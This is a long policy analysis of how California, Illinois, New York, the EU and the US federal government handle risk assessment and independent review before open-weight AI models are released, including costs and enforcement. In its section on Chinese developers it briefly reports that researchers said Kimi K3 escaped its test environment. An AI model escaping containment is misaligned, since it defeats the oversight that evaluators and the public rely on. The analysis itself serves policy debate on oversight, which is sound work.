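California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have their release decisions reviewed. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations, but expressly does not require developers to use them. An audit under the law assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor might examine the controls for a particular model, but would check whether they satisfy the law, not whether the weights are safe to publish.

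Legislators had considered reviewing the model more directly. A version analysed by the California State Assembly included assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft would have had auditors check whether the model met minimum safety requirements in state law. The final text included neither. Companies still have some reason to order an audit, because a court may consider it in a lawsuit over harm from a model. An early draft would have gone further by creating a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

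Under the companion law, only registered auditors may carry out these audits from 2029, according to the official summary and text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence, and the state can remove them from the register for violations. Each report must cover the auditor's findings, the remedies for any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The report goes to the company that ordered it.

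On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines for setting up the system forward into 2027. He also requested recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, including having verifiers check companies' risk assessments and stationing verifiers inside the companies. Either measure could bring California closer to what Wilson and Hine proposed, if the check came before release.

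Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. The auditor must have access to all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

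But this audit also examines the company, not the individual release. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes it as a check of compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. A developer that passed its audit in January 2028 could publish a model's weights in February. If it had skipped a test it had promised to run, the next auditor might not find out until 2029. The possibility of a fine, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, gives developers a reason to follow their procedures, but it cannot correct a bad judgement about a model that is already public.

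Separately, by the time it deploys each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks. The report must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently say so and still deploy the model. Illinois would have most of the review described above if it required an independent evaluator to sign this report before an open release.

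### Who could do the reviewing

At least four kinds of organization could take on the work.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government centre | Taxpayers | Does not need the developer's money and can use classified information | Politicians can interfere or cut its budget |
| Licensed private verifier | Usually the developer under review | Several can work at once, and the state can withdraw a licence | Developers may favour lenient verifiers |
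| Industry-funded standards body | Developers collectively | No single developer can dismiss it | The largest contributors may shape the standards |
| Contracted auditor | The developer under review | Can start immediately | The developer controls access and can end the contract |

Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, compares the government centre with the licensed verifiers. A government centre could easily consult the intelligence services and would have clear authority. But it might take too long, and a president could use control over releases for purposes other than safety. Private verifiers would be less exposed to political pressure, though they might approve releases without real scrutiny because the developers pay them.

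In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. Common funding would solve part of the payment problem, since a developer could not replace its reviewer after an unwelcome finding. But companies that mainly sell access to closed models would gain from strict rules that hold back free competitors, while developers of open models would want lenient rules. The body's decisions could therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on who contributed most of the money and held the votes.

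Contracted auditors already do some of this work, as SecureBio did for gpt-oss. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press reports that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations.

A combination seems better than any of the four options alone. An agency could assign licensed verifiers to do most of the testing and pay them from a common fund. A government centre could maintain the baseline, supply classified information and settle disagreements. The centre would need to be competent and have some protection from political pressure.

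### The state of CAISI

The obvious candidate in the United States is CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It has very little money for the job. Sexton, citing a paper by another think tank, gives its budget as $15 million, but $10 million a year is better supported. The Associated Press reports that amount, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received it in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. A pending bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

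The British government spends far more on its equivalent, the AI Security Institute. Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times and the staff at more than three times. Transformer also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published accounts of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may still have found some, since companies choose what to include.

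CAISI has respected technical staff, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. As of November, CAISI still had no permanent director.

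The centre has also stopped publishing its model assessments. Transformer reports that the administration ordered this in June, and members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. Outsiders can no longer judge the quality of the centre's work or tell whether political pressure has changed a finding. The loss is particularly important for open models, because developers and reviewers could have used published tests of existing models as a baseline.

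The White House is gaining influence over the centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The next month, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

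Both could happen, because CAISI had little influence when it was further away. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found that their work seemed to have had little effect on the decision. Neither the government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on CAISI's advice. To serve as an independent reviewer, CAISI would need more money, a legal duty to publish its conclusions, and a director whom the White House could not easily dismiss.

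### Delay, small developers and capture

Companies release new models every few months, while some government agencies take years to reach a decision. A slow review delays a model's benefits, and the review's evidence can go out of date as the baseline changes. The review could begin while the developer is still testing, and the law could limit how long it takes. A June 2026 executive order already provides for voluntary government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to restrict it.

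That default is riskier for open models, since a reviewer's delay could lead to an irreversible release. If the reviewer misses the first deadline, the rules could let the developer offer the model through a monitored interface but not yet publish the weights. By a second deadline, the government would have to either justify a restriction or let the developer publish. Without that second deadline, a reviewer could block publication indefinitely by never finishing the review.

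A long review would also be harder for a university group or a start-up than for a large company with a compliance department. A quick initial check could exempt most small developers, whose models usually have no dangerous abilities that existing models lack. Training compute could help select models for this check, but De Mooy warns that developers can stay below a compute limit and that later training can cheaply add dangerous abilities. The check should therefore also consider what the model can do and whether the developer intends to publish its weights. California's SB 813 offers another way to save effort by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, earlier audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements.

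Reviewers may also grow too close to the companies they review. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped that rule, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job once the audit is over. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise on standards. These engineers have useful knowledge, but they may favour tests that suit their employers.

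The risk of capture is a reason to design the review carefully, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the developer, whose conflict of interest is even greater. Having the agency assign reviewers would help, as would a waiting period before reviewers can join a company. The state could also have a second reviewer repeat a few reviews each year, without telling the first reviewer which ones. If one reviewer regularly passed models that others would have stopped, the agency would have evidence for withdrawing that reviewer's licence.

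## Who must assess: legal duties and foreign developers

US federal law does not require developers to assess a model before publishing its weights, so reviewers may have no assessment to check. A company that skips the assessment can also release sooner than a rival that does one.

### Why voluntary assessment breaks down

Imagine two developers that each expect to earn 10 units from their next open model. A proper assessment costs 1 unit in staff, computing and delay. If only one developer assesses its model, the other releases first and takes 3 units of business from it. Each unassessed release also costs both developers 2 units on average, because a serious accident would bring lawsuits and hasty regulation for the whole industry. The table shows what the first developer earns.

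| | Rival assesses | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer assesses** | 9 | 4 |
| **Developer skips** | 11 | 6 |

The developer earns 2 units more by skipping the assessment, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip and earn 6 units each, instead of the 9 each would earn if both assessed. A joint promise to assess does not solve this, since each company would still gain by breaking it.

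A fine solves the problem if it costs a company that skips the assessment more than 2 units on average. If regulators catch half of these companies, the fine must exceed 4. But if the law binds only one of the two developers, that developer earns 4 and its rival earns 11. This is roughly what American companies fear from a duty that Chinese companies can ignore.

Some developers have incentives to assess their models even without a legal duty. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss at length without one, and an assessment may pay for itself if a company's customers ask about safety. These incentives are weakest for a developer with no reputation to lose, and they may weaken for all developers when competition increases.

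### What a legal duty has to settle

A law requiring risk assessments must specify which models it covers. A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply, because compute is easy to measure and developers know before training whether they will pass the threshold, but compute is a poor predictor of danger. A capability threshold matches the risk better, but developers have to run some tests to find out whether they must do a full assessment. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups, even though their models' weights can do as much harm as a large company's.

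The law must also specify who is responsible for a modified model. Requiring a full assessment from everyone who fine-tunes an open model would make most of them stop, but with no requirement at all, someone could add a dangerous ability and publish the result unassessed. A reasonable compromise is to make the original developer assess the modifications it can foresee, including removal of the safeguards, and to put a new duty on people who add substantial capability.

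Partial protection from lawsuits may also be worthwhile for developers that comply. A developer that writes down a model's dangers creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, so its lawyers may advise it to write very little. Legal protection would give it a reason to be candid, but the protection should depend on the quality of the assessment, or a superficial assessment would get the same protection as a good one.

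*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes much narrower protection. David Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, argues that open developers should meet the same legal standards as everyone else on matters such as copyright and negligence. He would exempt only non-profit scientific research, and only if the developer limits the model to non-commercial use and gives access to verified researchers. A model released on those terms would not be open in the ordinary sense.

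### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 covers open models because of how it defines "deploy". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights makes a model available for all of these.

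The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A smaller developer of a covered model only has to report details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, so it could release the weights without publishing anything about their risks.

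SB 53 does not define a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, but a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. If Meta commits in its framework to withholding a certain kind of model, California can fine it for releasing one. The law makes firm commitments enforceable but does little about the vague ones that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

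The developer may publish its summary "before, or concurrently with" the model. For an open model, outsiders may therefore learn of a mistake too late to prevent the release.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is more useful, because it partly fixes the baseline. It covers a material contribution to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may disregard information only if people can already find it in "a source other than a foundation model". This limits how far the baseline can drift, because a developer cannot dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that an earlier AI model already gives the same one.

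The legal duties on frontier developers seem largely not to cover people who modify somebody else's model. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Somebody who strips the safeguards from an open model uses a tiny fraction of that.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than a day's sales, so it may not outweigh the gain from releasing early. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations, which makes the state more likely to hear about a skipped test. The duty to report safety incidents within 15 days is less effective for open models, because the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer of an open model may never learn of an incident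 on somebody else's computer.

New York first proposed a stronger law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the original RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself found that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* later replaced that text with one that closely follows California's, including the thresholds and the definition of "deploy". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

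The New York law has higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This is the nearest either state comes to requiring permission, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, not the model's risks. A developer that files and pays can publish any weights.

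### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and an explicit exemption for open-source models. It applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts those two duties if the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. An open model with a more restrictive licence does not qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

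The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer does not have to publish the assessment. The Act does not automatically forbid a release, but Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have already been published, a recall would mostly affect hosts and companies that obey the law.

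Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26. As in California, removing the safeguards would take far less computing power than that, so only the original developer is likely to consider it in an assessment.

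| Law | Open models under the main risk duties | Assessment required? | Publication required? | Duty not to release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Summary, no later than release | Only if the developer's framework contains one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Summary, no later than release | Only if the developer's framework contains one | $1 million, then $3 million |
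| EU AI Act | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Only if the Commission restricts the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds matters most for Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is between the two. If that is right, developers of the strongest Chinese open models have risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, regardless of revenue.

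### The federal review and its exemption

President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of advanced models on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not mention open weights, and it states that nothing in its section on the review authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

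The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss models if major developers declined to take part or the government drew its criteria too narrowly. The administration appears to have drawn them too narrowly when it completed the detailed framework in August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cited people familiar with the matter who said that the framework covered only closed American models with leading hacking capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said that the policy would not apply to open models.

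Some reports describe the exemption as one for American companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), for example, refers to open models "made by US companies". But if the framework covers only closed American models, Chinese models also fall outside it, whether open or closed. This conclusion depends on unnamed sources, because the government has kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released it.

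The exemption appears to have still been in place in early December 2026. On 29 September, Meta and Nvidia, which publish open models, joined other companies in a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, they also promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that breaks these public promises. But the auditor examines the company's controls, so the accord does not require anyone to review a particular set of weights before publication.

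Congress may go further after Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill on licensed verifiers, to override only state laws that are less strict. Such a law could add a federal review for open models without removing the duties in California and New York.

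### The argument over the exemption

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it later publishes the weights. He opposes a ban on open models. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that wider access to the newer model is no reason to exempt it from tests.

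He also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them within minutes. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning. This is true but not very persuasive, because a closed model's developer can monitor the fine-tuning and cut off the user. A better reply is that a reviewer can test a modified copy, so the ease of removing safeguards is a reason to review the model more thoroughly.

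In defending open models, the industry mostly argues against banning them. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials discussed restrictions on Chinese models, and 179 companies signed a letter of protest. CEPA reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others argued separately that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said restrictions would entrench the leading laboratories. One start-up founder predicted that hundreds of companies would fail at once.

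These are good reasons to keep open models available, but a 30-day review would still leave them available. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the companies' letter itself asked for continued access "with proportionate safeguards". Anthropic did not sign the letter. It wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and, like Nvidia, is arguing for rules that suit its business.

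The strongest argument for the exemption is that open models still trail the best closed ones. Reviewing an open model may achieve little if a closed model with the same hacking ability is already on sale. A month's delay would also be harder on small developers than on OpenAI. But the framework's capability threshold would already exclude weaker models without a special rule for open ones. The exemption therefore matters only for open models that exceed the threshold, and defenders most need a head start on those.

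### What Chinese developers publish about risk

Of the four best-known Chinese developers, Z.ai has come closest to a release assessment, with the framework by Tse and colleagues and the staged release of GLM-5.3.

The others have tended to publish ordinary safety tests. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, eight months after publishing the model's weights. The company rated the model as moderately safe on its own and safer with an external filter. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes automated attempts to provoke harmful answers and compares the results with those of other Chinese models. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 focuses on training and performance. A few months later, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that detect unsafe requests and answers.

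These documents are more than a year old, and none of the tests in them resembles OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

Chinese law requires an assessment before a developer offers a model to the public in China, but the assessment is about content. Just Security explains that the developer must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that the model meets strict content controls. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass this assessment.

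Outsiders have done some of the missing assessments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, and Britain's AI Security Institute found the cybersecurity safeguards on Chinese open models easy to bypass. MacCarthy also cites researchers who said that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment but had not broken into anyone else's systems. Anyone can do such work without the developer's cooperation once the weights are public, but by then it cannot affect the decision to release.

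### Conditions on market access and government purchasing

American law can influence a Chinese developer by setting conditions on what the developer wants from the United States, such as access to its market. Just Security proposes that any model, open or closed, should have to pass tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. The US government could withdraw a model later if new tests revealed a flaw. China could not easily object to the principle, since it already screens foreign models before they reach its public.

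This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate before publication if it hoped to sell its paid interface to Americans or have American cloud companies offer its models. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, so there was at least a short period in which a failed test could have driven away customers. A developer that publishes mainly for prestige, or for customers at home, would have much less to lose.

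Once the weights are on the internet, a market ban can still stop banks, hospitals and software companies from using the model openly, but it does not stop a criminal who has a copy. The ban would therefore be a good way to protect American businesses from backdoors or unreliable behaviour, but a poor way to prevent deliberate misuse. It would also deprive defenders of tools such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its servers.

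A government agency could require a release assessment for any open model in a product it buys, instead of banning Chinese models from its systems, as officials have discussed. The requirement would also cover American products built on Qwen. Suppliers would then prefer models with good documentation, and a Chinese developer that wanted their business might provide it. Because an agency controls its own contracts, it can apply the condition as easily after a model is published as before. But the condition affects only what the government buys, so a developer with few customers among government suppliers can disregard it.

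### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open model would be easier to enforce than critics claim, because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A law could require platforms to ask for an assessment before listing a powerful new model, and to remove any model that fails a review.

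The first of these duties is more useful, since it applies before the platform distributes the weights. A developer could still publish elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's ModelScope, but it would reach fewer Western users. Removal works less well. A platform can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but the fingerprint changes when someone fine-tunes or shrinks the model, and people can share the files directly.

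Cloud providers matter most for very large models, since people can run small ones on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 11 times the memory of a powerful personal computer with 128 gigabytes. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, and a provider could refuse to offer the model. Stopping customers from loading it privately on rented machines is harder, because the provider would have to inspect what they run.

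MacCarthy compares such rules to gun laws, which reduce violence even though some criminals still get guns. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is a closer comparison because a file is so easy to copy. Governments can make illegal files harder to find but have never eliminated them.

Whether removing a model from the main platforms is enough depends on who causes the harm. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a model. Ninety are casual users, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and ten are determined experts, each with a 5% chance. Together they would cause 0.59 disasters on average. If removal deters all the casual users but none of the experts, that falls by only about 15%, to 0.50. The same policy could achieve far more against sexual imagery made without consent, where casual users cause much of the harm.

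### International agreement

An agreement with China could affect the release itself, because the Chinese government can stop Moonshot from publishing and the American government cannot. China's draft export controls would strengthen its legal power to do so. MacCarthy thinks agreement is possible on narrow technical dangers that threaten both countries, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He notes that the two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. He also argues that the United States gives up leverage when it exempts open models, because it could otherwise offer market access in return for compliance with shared tests.

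Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing. That would answer the suspicion that American tests are disguised protectionism. But both countries would have to trust the agency with unpublished weights and agree on what counts as too dangerous. In September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which is still far from a shared rule about releases.

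Open weights would make one part of such an agreement easier to verify. If China promised that its developers would not publish models above a certain level of biological capability, American experts could download each new Chinese model and test it. They would detect many violations, and the threat of losing market access or ending cooperation might discourage further ones, but the copies already in circulation could not be recalled.

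## What each policy costs, and who pays

Export controls and release assessments both burden people who have no intention of misusing a model. Complying with the rules takes staff, computing and legal advice. Developers and users have to wait for permission or test results, and people lose the benefits of any model they can no longer get. The government also spends money on running either policy.

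| Cost | Export control on downloads | Release assessment | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Classifying the model, applying for a licence and checking recipients | Testing the model, writing up the results and paying a reviewer | Developers |
| Delay | Waiting for the licence and then for an identity check | Waiting for the tests and the review | Developers and users |
| Lost use | Falls on people in restricted countries and on anyone who cannot prove who they are | Falls on everyone if the developer withholds the model | Users |
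| Public administration | Licensing officers and investigators | Review staff and tests of existing models | Taxpayers, unless developers pay fees |

Whoever first pays for compliance may pass the cost on. A company that sells access to a closed model can add the cost to its price. Open weights are free to download, so their developer has to recover the money elsewhere, for example from a hosted version, or publish fewer models, which leaves users with fewer to choose from.

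### Checking recipients or assessing models

The cost of checking recipients rises with every download, while an assessment costs the same however many people download the model. Suppose, with invented prices, that one know-your-customer check costs $5 and one assessment, including independent review, costs $2 million. The costs are equal at

$2,000,000 ÷ $5 = 400,000 recipients

For a model with 50,000 recipients, the checks would cost $250,000, an eighth as much as the assessment. With 4 million recipients, they would cost $20 million, ten times as much.

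The $5 excludes users' time. If a check takes ten minutes and a user's time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs the user another $5, and the break-even point falls to 200,000 recipients. But a platform such as Hugging Face could check each person once and accept the result for every later model. If the same 400,000 people downloaded ten models, separate checks would cost $20 million, as much as ten assessments, while reusable checks would cost $2 million. The platform would then have to protect identity documents for all its users.

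Real prices could be very different. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that an attacker would have a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so a developer matching that budget could easily spend $2 million. Assessing a simple model would cost much less. The break-even point would fall to 40,000 recipients if an assessment cost $200,000, or if a check thorough enough for export control cost $50.

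The total also depends on how many models the policy covers. In another invented example, developers publish 50 models a year, each with a million recipients. A quick screening test costs $20,000 and shows that five of the models need closer attention.

| Policy | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check every recipient of every model | 50 × 1 million × $5 | $250 million |
| Fully assess every model | 50 × $2 million | $100 million |
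| Screen every model, then check recipients of five | 50 × $20,000 + 5 × 1 million × $5 | $26 million |
| Screen every model, then fully assess five | 50 × $20,000 + 5 × $2 million | $11 million |

Most of the saving comes from limiting the checks to five models, which cuts the cost by $224 million to $26 million. Replacing those checks with assessments saves another $15 million, bringing the cost to $11 million. The $26 million estimate is probably too low, because officials would have to study the five models before deciding on licences. The $11 million could also rise if some assessments led the developer to vet its users.

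### The cost of waiting

The delay from a slow review can cost more than the tests. If a new model is worth $3 a month more to each of a million users than the best model they already have, a 30-day review costs those users about $3 million, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. If the improvement is worth 50 cents a month, they lose $500,000.

Paying for a faster review may therefore make sense. Spending an extra $1 million to halve the waiting time would save users $1.5 million in the first case but only $250,000 in the second. An identity check usually delays each person by much less than a month, but under an export control everyone might first have to wait for the developer's licence.

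### Modified versions

Assessments become expensive if the law requires one from everyone who modifies a model. Developers had built 100,000 models on Meta's Llama family by early 2025. If each needed even a brief assessment, at a hypothetical $1,000, the total would be $100 million, or as much as 50 full assessments. Most of the money would be spent on harmless models, and many of those paying would be students, hobbyists and small companies.

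The law therefore needs a threshold or an exemption for minor modifications. If only 1% of the modified versions needed an assessment, the cost would fall to $1 million. But everyone who modified a model would still have to work out whether they were exempt. If that took each of them 15 minutes and their time was worth $40 an hour, it would add another $1 million, so the rule has to be simple. The European Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is fairly simple to check for anyone who knows both figures.

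An exemption also lets some improved models through. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned. On standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones in every size class. The advantage was largest for small models, which are also the cheapest to modify. These tests do not measure dangerous abilities, but the results suggest that assessing only the original model could underestimate what modified versions can do.

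### Why small developers pay more

A fixed assessment cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. At a hypothetical price of $2 million, an assessment would take 0.4% of a year's revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and 40% from a start-up with $5 million. A university group with a $1 million grant could not afford one. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and testing staff over many models.

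A $2 million assessment adds proportionally more to the cost of a model trained with less computation. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so the assessment would add 1.4%. Training a model with 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million, so the assessment would more than double the total cost.

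This is a good reason to exempt models trained with little computing power. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that threshold may be too high if affordability is the concern. It would exempt the developers of the largest Chinese training runs, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations and would cost about $28 million on the same assumptions. An assessment would add about 7% to that cost, which those developers could probably afford.

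The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source developers reduces costs for large companies as well as small ones. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes the exemption as unusual among AI laws.

The government could also pay for small developers' assessments. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for only five at $2 million each, so taxpayers would have to provide more money, or large developers would have to pay fees to fund them.

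### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gives a much larger estimate of the cost of AI regulation. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster.

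More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much tax revenue faster adoption produces. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and its members would save money if states had fewer rules. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The total is therefore of almost no use for estimating the cost of assessing an open model before release.

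### What users would lose

Much of the evidence on what open models are worth to American companies comes from politicians who want those companies to use fewer Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open models. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization, and that no American open model competes at the price and performance the market demands.

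The committees have an interest in this conclusion, because the more attractive Chinese models appear, the stronger the committees' case for an American alternative. Both chairmen are Republicans who want tighter limits on Chinese technology. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the findings, is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". But the companies gave much the same reasons for their choices. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, reports that all three select models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility".

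According to Uren's account of the report, American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. The typical difference may be much smaller. *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, puts the price of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at roughly a fifth of the price of leading American models.

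A company that processes a billion tokens a month with a Chinese model at 50 cents per million pays $500. An American model at five to 30 times the price would cost it $2,500 to $15,000. If the company lost the Chinese model and had to switch to the American one, its monthly bill would rise by $2,000 to $14,500. The increase would be much smaller if another cheap open model did the job almost as well.

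These prices are for models that somebody else hosts. As Uren points out, the committees did not work out what it costs companies to run open models on their own machines. The download is free, but the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $92,000 a month, assuming $2 an hour each. A company would need a very large workload to justify that cost, though it could run a small model on one machine.

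The committees' findings mainly concern what restricting Chinese models would cost American companies. An export control on American open models would hurt foreign users first, though many of them could switch to Chinese models at little cost. Release assessments would deprive users only of models that developers withhold, restrict, or cannot afford to assess.

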